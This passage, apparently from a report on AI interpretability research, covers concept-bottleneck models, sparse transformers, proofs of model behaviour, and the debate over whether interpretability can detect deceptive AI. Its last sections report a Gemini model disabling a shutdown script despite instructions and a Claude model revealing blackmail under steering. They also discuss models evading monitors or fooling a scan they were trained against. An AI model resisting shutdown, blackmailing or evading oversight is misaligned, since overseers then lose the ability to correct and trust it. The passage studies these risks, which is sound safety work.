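The vector k is a sum of directions for the named concepts, each multiplied by its score. The vector u is a similar sum over concepts that the model learned without labels, and e is whatever remains.

To choose a token, the model scores each one in the vocabulary by multiplying h by that token's fixed list of weights. Each score is therefore also a sum, with one term for each concept. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot is about to recommend something for a headache, and only two tokens are plausible, "paracetamol" and an invented brand, "PainAway".

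| Source of the score | "paracetamol" | "PainAway" |
|---|---|---|
| Named concept: pain relief | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Named concept: advertising | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Concepts without labels | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Remainder | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The advertising concept has a score of 0.5 here, and its direction multiplied by the weights for "PainAway" gives 3, so it contributes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The difference of 0.8 between the totals gives "PainAway" a probability of 69%. If the engineers remove the advertising concept, the totals become 2.3 for "PainAway" and 3.2 for the alternative, and the probability of "PainAway" falls to 29%. The engineers can calculate this effect before running the model again, which they can't do with a probe or an ordinary steering vector.

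When they do this, they have to hold the remainder, e, at its old value. Since e is defined as h − k − u, recomputing it would restore the removed contribution.

Simple subtraction has the side effect of raising every token to which the suppressed concept contributes negatively. Subtracting the advertising concept raised "paracetamol" by 0.2 for this reason. When Guide Labs suppressed a concept for academic and commercial publishing this way, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. Guide Labs now subtracts only the positive contributions.

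The exact sum covers only the last step of the computation. It doesn't explain why the advertising concept scored 0.5, because that score comes from 32 layers that are as hard to read as those of any other model. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

### Labelling more than a trillion tokens

To train the concept module, Guide Labs needed labels for its entire training text. It split a sample of 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a 24-billion-parameter language model tag each one. The model produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then learned to assign the resulting concepts and labelled about 11 billion passages, or 1.5 trillion tokens. The final list has 33,732 labels.

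The computing for this was modest. The smaller model has about 0.6 billion parameters, so labelling the full text took roughly

2 × 0.6 billion × 1.5 trillion ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ operations

or a little over 2% of the 7.6 × 10²² operations that Guide Labs used to train Steerling. The first round of tagging adds to this, but it covered a far smaller amount of text. Most of the effort was probably in designing and checking the process.

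The labels fit the text only loosely. On passages the labelling model had not trained on, a judge model gave the labels an average relevance score of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. Guide Labs also showed people lists of words associated with 100 of the concepts. These people found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent. For a subset of 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names higher than names written by other people (3.98 against 3.50). So the automatic names are good when there is a clear concept to name, which is not always the case.

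Labels from a model can also be inconsistent. Barbiero and colleagues asked three vision-language models which of two images was redder. The models disagreed in most cases, and two could change their answer when the images swapped places. This is only indirect evidence about labels for text.

For safety, what the list covers matters as much as its accuracy. About 33,600 of the labels describe subject matter, and science makes up 38% of the whole list. Around 80 describe tone and only 8 concern alignment. The pharmacy could easily find concepts for headaches and vaccines, but might find none for playing down a customer's symptoms.

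The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters. With the same list, its share falls as the model grows, from 89% for a model whose other parts have about 10 million parameters to 12% at 1.5 billion. Guide Labs expects less than 1% in the largest models. However, it also hopes to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept needs two vectors as long as an activation, which has 4,096 numbers in Steerling, so a million of them would take

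2 × 4,096 × 1,000,000 ≈ 8.2 billion parameters

which is as many as the whole of Steerling has now.

### Why scores against other models don't show the cost

Guide Labs reports that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. The scores below are averages over seven tests for the base models and a partly different set of six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

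| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 11% behind, which fits the claimed 10%. After instruction training, the other models average 45.4 and Steerling is 26% behind. The 10% figure therefore describes the base model, not the instruction-trained model a pharmacy would use.

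Neither gap measures the cost of interpretability, because these models differ from Steerling in almost everything. Steerling had less compute, which counts against it, but its training data is newer and better filtered than Llama 2's. It is also a diffusion language model. Instead of writing from left to right, it starts with a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in one at a time, beginning with the one it is most confident about. (Guide Labs chose this partly because a model that has trained on blanks gives a meaningful answer when someone blanks out a word to see whether it mattered.)

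Some of Steerling's weaknesses came from ordinary training mistakes that would have needed the same repair in an opaque model. Guide Labs gradually increased the share of blanks too far during training, and the model lost about a quarter of its peak score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Only slightly more than 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the main training run were mathematics or code, so the model was weak at both. A further run on 150 billion tokens raised its MMLU score by 17 percentage points.

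To isolate how much a concept module degrades performance, researchers have to train two versions of a model that differ only in the module, on the same data and with the same compute. The version with the module uses some of its compute on the module, so it has to be smaller or train on fewer tokens. Guide Labs ran such comparisons with small diffusion and left-to-right models. For each compute budget, it trained models of several sizes and estimated the lowest loss achievable with that budget.

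### A constant penalty or a growing one

Madsen and colleagues summarise the result as a "small, fixed" offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale. This sounds as though the interpretable model is always worse by the same amount. But the offset they describe is a shift in the scaling exponents, which is something else. They fit the lowest loss L at compute C with

L = a × C^α

where a more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows.

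| | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right models | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion models | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Dividing one loss by the other gives the relative penalty:

L with concepts / L without concepts = constant × C^(α with − α without)

For the left-to-right models the difference in exponents is −0.010, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio by 10^(−0.010) ≈ 0.977. Suppose the interpretable model's loss is 5% higher at 10²⁰ operations. It would be 2.6% higher at 10²¹, 0.3% higher at 10²² and 2% lower at 10²³. The penalty would stay at 5% only if the exponents were identical, and if the difference were +0.010, it would grow to 12.5% over the same range.

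There are good reasons to be cautious about the exponents, which imply a shrinking penalty and so a better result than Guide Labs claims. In the smallest interpretable models, the concept module is larger than the rest of the model, which puts them at a disadvantage that fades as the rest grows. Guide Labs itself thinks this makes the slope too steep. It could also hide a penalty that grows with scale, because the fading disadvantage pushes the measured ratio in the opposite direction.

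The comparison also covers a narrow range of compute. The paper refers to three orders of magnitude, but the budgets for the small models run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. The budgets for models with and without the module overlap only from 10¹⁹ to roughly 10²⁰. Steerling used several hundred times more compute than that. Guide Labs extended the simple formula to Steerling and got a predicted loss of 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A more flexible formula predicted 2.61, which is fairly close.

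That second prediction shows that developers can roughly foresee how well an interpretable model will perform at a larger size. But Guide Labs did not train an 8-billion-parameter model without the concept module, so the performance penalty for interpretability at that size is unmeasured. For the small models, the paper gives the size of the penalty only as points on a graph. The results are evidence against a penalty that grows quickly at small scale.

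The other exponent in the comparison describes how fast the best model size grows with the compute budget. For left-to-right models, it rose from 0.528 to 0.621 with the concept module. With ten times more compute, the best ordinary model would be about 3.4 times larger and the best interpretable one about 4.2 times larger. If this holds beyond small models, a developer who follows the formula will end up with a larger model that needs more computing for every answer.

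### What happens without the extra channel

The penalty might be small for a simpler reason. The sum of k, u and e is exactly the original activation h, whatever the concepts are, so the module leaves Steerling's output unchanged in normal use, when every channel is on. A company could skip the module whenever nobody wants an explanation, which would save most of the cost of running it.

The equal-compute comparison therefore measures how the module's computation and organizing the model around concepts during training affect performance, but not how predicting from concepts alone would affect it. Guide Labs randomly switches off the remainder during training so that the model relies less on it, but the model can still use it.

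Madsen and colleagues tested a version without the remainder, at about 1.5 billion parameters. Its loss was clearly higher from the start and stayed higher. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible of four endings to a passage, accuracy fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Guide Labs decided to keep the remainder. The version without it still had all of its unlabeled concepts, so a model restricted to named concepts would probably have done worse.

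Guide Labs also measures how much of each prediction comes from concepts, and the figure for the base model is 87.6%. That figure includes both named and unlabelled concepts, and there are three times as many unlabelled ones. In the pharmacy example, "paracetamol" gets 1.8 from named concepts, 0.9 from unlabelled ones and 0.3 from the remainder. Concepts therefore account for 90% of its score by this measure, although named concepts account for only 60%.

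Barbiero and colleagues compared an ordinary language model with four interpretable ones, all built on the same small GPT-2-style backbone and trained on simple children's stories. They labelled the stories with 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the prediction loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

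| Design | Extra channel | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | – | Lowest |
| Plain concept bottleneck | None | More than ten times higher |
| Bottleneck with a free channel | Unrestricted | Within a small factor of the ordinary model |
| Copy of the Steerling design | Trained to avoid information that the concepts contain | Within a small factor of the ordinary model |
| Bottleneck with an isolated channel | Can't affect how the concept part trains | Lowest of the four interpretable models |

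A tenfold rise in perplexity adds about 2.3 to the loss, a very large gap for a language model. The researchers' isolated design nearly closes this gap by training the two parts separately. The concept part learns to predict as well as it can alone, and the extra channel then learns to add what is missing, without sending any training signal back to the concept part. Switching the channel off therefore leaves the model that training on concepts alone would have produced. When the researchers switched it off, perplexity rose to about the level of the plain bottleneck.

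Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". That conclusion is too strong for these results, because their model relies on a channel nobody can read and loses accuracy when they close it. The design does keep the readable part intact and let engineers see how much the unreadable channel adds. Their claim to match ordinary models also goes slightly beyond their own description of the results, in which the unreadable channel closes most of the gap.

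The experiment is tiny by current standards. The ordinary model has 4.2 million parameters and the interpretable ones have 4.9 to 9.8 million, which favours the interpretable ones somewhat. A plain bottleneck might do much better with thousands of concepts instead of 623. Still, the result agrees with Guide Labs' test on a model hundreds of times larger, where removing the remainder also made the model worse.

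In a separate test on Steerling-8B itself, Barbiero and colleagues left out the unlabelled concepts and measured how many of the named ones the final activation depends on. About 500, or 1.5% of the list, accounted for nearly all of it. They applied a similar test to the chain of thought of Qwen2.5 and found that its predictions were largely independent of the written reasoning. The named concepts therefore reflect the computation much more closely than a written explanation does. But 500 concepts per prediction are far too many for a person to read, and keeping only 16 made the predictions worse.

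### Controlling the model through its concepts

A readable concept is useful for control only if changing it changes the output. Barbiero and colleagues measured how much changing a concept shifted next-token probabilities. The free extra channel absorbed most of the effect, reducing it to about a third of that in the plain bottleneck. With the isolated channel, the effect was about twice as large as with the free one. The copy of the Steerling design had the weakest effect of the four.

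This result is less damaging to Steerling than it looks, because the researchers intervened on the Steerling copy differently. They changed the concept scores directly in the other models, but in the Steerling copy they added concept directions to early layers, as Guide Labs does when it steers, so the later layers could dilute the change. When they instead measured how often the model used words related to a concept, the Steerling copy had the sharpest contrast. Suppressing the concept brought the probability of those words close to zero, and adding it raised the probability about as high as in the plain bottleneck.

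After Steerling's main training run, roughly a third of its concepts, mostly rarer ones, never became active however strongly the researchers pushed the model toward them. Guide Labs had hoped the model would respond to its built-in directions without further work, but the training had not included such pushes. The researchers therefore added four short phases in which they injected concepts and rewarded the model for expressing them, using about 400 million tokens labelled word by word. In a trial with and without these phases, ordinary test scores hardly changed.

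They scored steering much as AxBench does, but used only two ratings, one for the presence of the concept and one for the quality of the text.

| | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, after the main run | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the extra training, steering nearly matched prompting, but the comparison was with prompting on the earlier, weaker version of the model, and prompting may have improved too. As with ordinary models, steering expresses the concept more strongly than prompting but harms the text more. Having the direction built in saves the work of finding it, but there is no evidence yet that it prevents this harm.

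### Removing most of the connections

A concept bottleneck labels the last step of a model's computation but leaves the earlier steps as hard to interpret as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers instead forced most of a model's weights to zero during training, so that each component has few connections and the model's circuits are easier to trace. This method doesn't require a list of concepts, but it also doesn't provide labels, so researchers still have to work out what each part means.

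To measure the benefit, the team took a set of simple tasks and, for each one, removed as much of the network as it could while the model still did the task. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with a similar pretraining loss. When the team instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary for the behaviour as well as sufficient.

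Individual weights in such models can be interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested weights one at a time in sparse and dense models, including a sparse model trained on code. Zero weights need no explanation, and the paper found that a substantial share of the nonzero ones could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. One weight can still take part in several circuits and do something different in each, so explaining individual weights does not yet explain the whole model.

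Sparse models require far more additional compute than Steerling's concept module. OpenAI's researchers estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply full tables of numbers. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the processor multiplies them all anyway, it does 1,000 multiplications for each useful one. Better software or hardware could reduce some of this waste. At present, a pharmacy that spends $1,000 a month running its chatbot would have to spend at least $100,000 a month to run an equally good sparse one.

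OpenAI's researchers also tried to get some of the benefit for dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" at each layer that convert one model's activations into the other's. A text can then pass through a mix of dense and sparse layers, and the combined model still predicts well. Customers could keep using the dense model while engineers study its sparse partner. That would avoid the higher cost of running a sparse model, but not the cost of training one, and the engineers would still have to test their findings on the dense model.

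## Whether understanding a model can guarantee its behaviour

A pharmacy can use a probe that misses some dangerous messages, because a pharmacist or a second monitor may catch them. A developer about to release a very capable model would like a stronger assurance that the model won't deceive people or seek power in situations nobody has tested. Supporters of the strong form of interpretability hope that understanding the model can provide that assurance.

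### A brain scan before release

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that examining a model's internal computations might reveal deception that behavioural tests miss. A deceptive model can behave well whenever someone is watching, so he thought testing its behaviour was a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. He wanted a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including lying, power-seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment.

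Amodei also wanted the scan to stay independent of training, like exam questions that students never see in advance. He therefore advised against training a production model directly on what the scan finds. He also warned against consulting the scan too often during one training run, because each change made in response leaks a little information about the scan into training.

Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei said he would also "bet strongly" on a sophisticated and reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He worried that extremely capable AI might arrive first, perhaps in 2026 or 2027. For the time being, he opposed a law requiring such scans because it wasn't clear what companies should be required to do.

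As of late 2026, Anthropic uses tools that examine a model's internals in its pre-release audits. These tools have had some success, but they do not reliably detect problems. In AuditBench they did worse than behavioural tools, the best of which still failed in 42% of investigations. Amodei's longer-term bet will not be settled for years.

### Testing the case against

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explained why he had changed his mind. He argued that explanations of models are incomplete, and that the missing part may be the dangerous one. He also argued that failing to find a trait shows little unless researchers know how often the method misses it, and that there are too few real examples of the worst failures to measure that.

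Supporters largely accept that explanations are incomplete. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. The features found would then be about 3% of the total at best. A commenter on Nanda's post doubted that any published explanation had accounted for more than 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it covered.

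The missing part may not matter, however. Another commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part, leaving out any deception hidden in the rest. But a feature with a harmless label can still carry extra information in its exact strength, so this might not remove the deception. Many individually understandable rules might also combine into something nobody expected. Bushnaq's estimate for autoencoders also suggests that the stripped-down model would currently be a poor substitute for the full one.

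The premise about miss rates needs a correction. A clean scan is always some evidence of safety if the scan catches dangerous models more often than it flags safe ones. Suppose a share p of models has a dangerous trait, and the scan misses a share m of those but never flags a safe model. Then

chance of the trait after a clean scan = (p × m) / (p × m + 1 − p)

If one model in ten has the trait and the scan misses 5% of those models, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has the trait from 10% to about 0.6%. If the scan misses 60%, the chance falls only to 6.3%. A developer who doesn't know the scan's miss rate can't tell which of these applies.

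Measuring a very low miss rate would take many examples. Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To show with 95% confidence that a scan misses no more than 0.1% of dangerous models, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 such models without a miss. AuditBench has only 56 models. Even with 3,000, the result would apply to real deception only if the deception researchers planted in the test models were similar enough to it.

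The scarcity of real examples is the premise that has changed most. Amodei wrote in 2025 that nobody had solid evidence of deception and power-seeking in truly real-world settings. Since then, models have broken into outside companies' systems, and Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on other unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. Researchers have more incidents to study, but still too few to calculate a miss rate. The incidents are also hard to label. A deception detector needs examples in which the model believed something other than what it wrote, and Anthropic's investigators disagreed about what counts as a belief.

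One of Nanda's commenters thinks nobody needs to prove that a model contains no deception, because it is enough to know whether deception is rising or falling from one generation to the next. That would be easier, and even a scan that misses half of all cases could show a trend, as long as it keeps missing the same share. If newer models represent deception in a way the scan can't read, the measured level will fall even if the true level stays the same.

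### Two checks with a shared blind spot

Nanda thinks that people notice the flaws in behavioural tests but fail to ask whether interpretability has flaws just as serious. He expects neither to give high reliability against an AI far more intelligent than people, though he says he isn't very confident about this, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might find something better. He thinks interpretability can add a "de-correlated signal", a check that tends to fail in different cases from the others. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called himself a "big convert to probes" and argued for a portfolio of methods. Robert Wiblin, who introduced the interview, wrote that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead".

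How much a second check adds depends on which cases it misses. Suppose the pharmacy has 100 conversations in which its chatbot gave dangerous advice. A language-model monitor catches 60 of them and a probe catches 50. The share that gets past both is

share both miss = share the monitor misses × share of those that the probe also misses

If the probe does as well on the monitor's 40 misses as on everything else, it catches half of them. Together the two miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the conversations and catch the other 80.

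Now suppose that 25 of the 100 conversations are in Polish, and that neither detector works in Polish because the engineers built both using English examples. The monitor's 60 catches and the probe's 50 all come from the 75 English conversations. The monitor misses 15 English conversations, and the probe, which misses a third of English cases, misses 5 of those 15. Together they miss these 5 and all 25 Polish conversations, so they catch 70. Each detector alone catches as many conversations as before, but adding the probe to the monitor now catches 10 more instead of 20.

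A third detector built on the same English examples could find at most 5 more cases. One that caught only 40% of cases in each language would find about 12 of the remaining 30. The pharmacy should therefore choose its next detector by how many of the cases missed by the others it catches. It would also have to count false alarms, because two detectors that each flag 1% of harmless messages can together flag up to 2%.

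Results from Anthropic's two-stage system suggest that probes and language models have partly different blind spots, but those results come from known attacks. A model might still learn to evade both. Developers can also give every check the same blind spot by building them all from one list of dangerous traits.

### Proofs for a very small model

A mathematical proof covers every input, so it doesn't depend on which cases were tested. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, produced such proofs for 151 tiny transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Each model received four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and had to output the largest. The models had a single attention layer and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

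Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a model's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular model therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy.

The simplest program tries all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. To do less work, the researchers used their explanation of the models to check whole groups of inputs at once. The attention component gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, then copies what it attends to. The researchers computed the explained part of the model and assumed the worst case for the rest.

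Suppose that for one group of inputs, the explained part puts the right answer at least 5 points ahead of every other answer. If three unexplained parts can each reduce this lead by at most 1 point, the lead is at least 2, and the program can count the whole group as correct. With six such parts, the lead could fall to −1, so the program has to count the group as wrong, even if the six parts never all reduce the lead at once in practice.

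| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

Using the explanation, the proof needed far less computing but gave a weaker guarantee. Among the proofs that needed the least computing, the guarantee was tighter for models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which also lists follow-up work from 2024 and 2025, presents such proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give a tight guarantee with little computing. Grading explanations may be the most practical use of these proofs for now.

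Larger models make the problem much harder. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens, far too many to test. For every part of a model they can't explain, researchers must either check many combinations, which takes more computation, or assume the worst, which weakens the guarantee. These worst cases build up, even within a single layer. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the errors they had to allow for were orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless.

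A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. "Name the largest number" can be stated exactly, but nobody can write a formula for "never play down a customer's symptoms" or list all the messages customers might send.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested settling for typical cases instead of worst cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that funded their project, is pursuing this idea. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to estimate from a model's weights how often it will fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to turn up in tests. This matters most for rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a chatbot fails less than once in a billion conversations, testers would need about 3 billion conversations without a failure.

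ARC's rule is that such estimates must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to parts of the model as well as to its outputs. If the activations of two neurons rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator may not assume that they do so on other inputs. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of the "mechanistic" methods it wants.

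The best result so far is an algorithm that estimates an MLP's average output on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. But its accuracy is an average over networks with random weights, and a trained language model's weights are not random. ARC still needs ways to find the structure that training adds, handle real users' inputs, and define good behaviour mathematically. Even complete success would not prove that a model behaves well, because an estimate can be wrong.

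ARC would then train the model until the estimated rate of catastrophe was acceptably low. Amodei advised against something close to this, because a model trained against a measurement may learn to fool it. Winer answers that the estimator has to stay accurate under such training, which makes it harder to build.

### Two laboratories change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped making complete reverse-engineering its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that progress toward that aim had been disappointing and that most existing methods worked poorly on large models that use tools and reason at length. The team also wanted its research to be useful within about ten years, and gave extra weight to the possibility that AI as capable as people would arrive in two to five years.

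The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, tests on current models that stand in for a problem expected in future ones. It thinks it would have recognised the limits of sparse autoencoders sooner if it had measured them this way in 2024 instead of by reconstruction error. It also tries the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems and sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although its behaviour looked like self-preservation. When the researchers wrote that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

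This fits an older complaint in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. The success of probes is a good reason to think the complaint is overstated.

Anthropic announced its own change on 3 December 2026, less than two years after Amodei's essay. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Full understanding is no longer the team's main focus. It now concentrates more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of detail.

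Google DeepMind's team often found that it could manage without examining a model's internals. Anthropic's team gives nearly the opposite reason for its change. It says safety work increasingly needs internal evidence, because investigators have to explain real incidents and the chain of thought is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In 2025, Nanda had rated chain-of-thought monitoring an easier gain than interpretability. If that monitoring becomes less useful, internal methods have more to add.

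Some researchers object that judging work only by performance on tasks will lose the understanding that would carry over to new failures. The pharmacy's engineers might find a steering vector that stops the chatbot from agreeing with customers who dismiss chest pain, and so improve their test score without learning why it agreed. If it agreed because it defers to anyone who sounds sure, it will also accept a wrong dose from a confident customer, and the score would not show this. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post adds that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and asks how Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would change.

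*A Pragmatic Vision* describes earlier work by Lindsey himself that gives some evidence for this. His team explores freely and uses tasks mainly as a final check. While studying Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found several steering vectors that completely stopped the model from writing that it was being tested, but did not bring out the blackmail that other vectors revealed. A team that chose a vector only by how well it suppressed those written remarks might have judged the model safer than it was. Research on the Assistant Axis also began with a vague question, "What is the Assistant?", and a month or two without a clear goal.

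Google DeepMind's team accepts part of this. It warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, and it regards full reverse-engineering as one of several bets that others may reasonably pursue. It also counts a correct prediction as progress, even if the understanding behind it fixes nothing. For example, the pharmacy's engineers could predict that their chatbot will accept a wrong dose from a customer who claims to be a nurse, and then test the prediction. Finding out why a chatbot defers to people takes longer than raising a score on an existing test, and a team that expects very capable AI within a few years may decide it can't wait.
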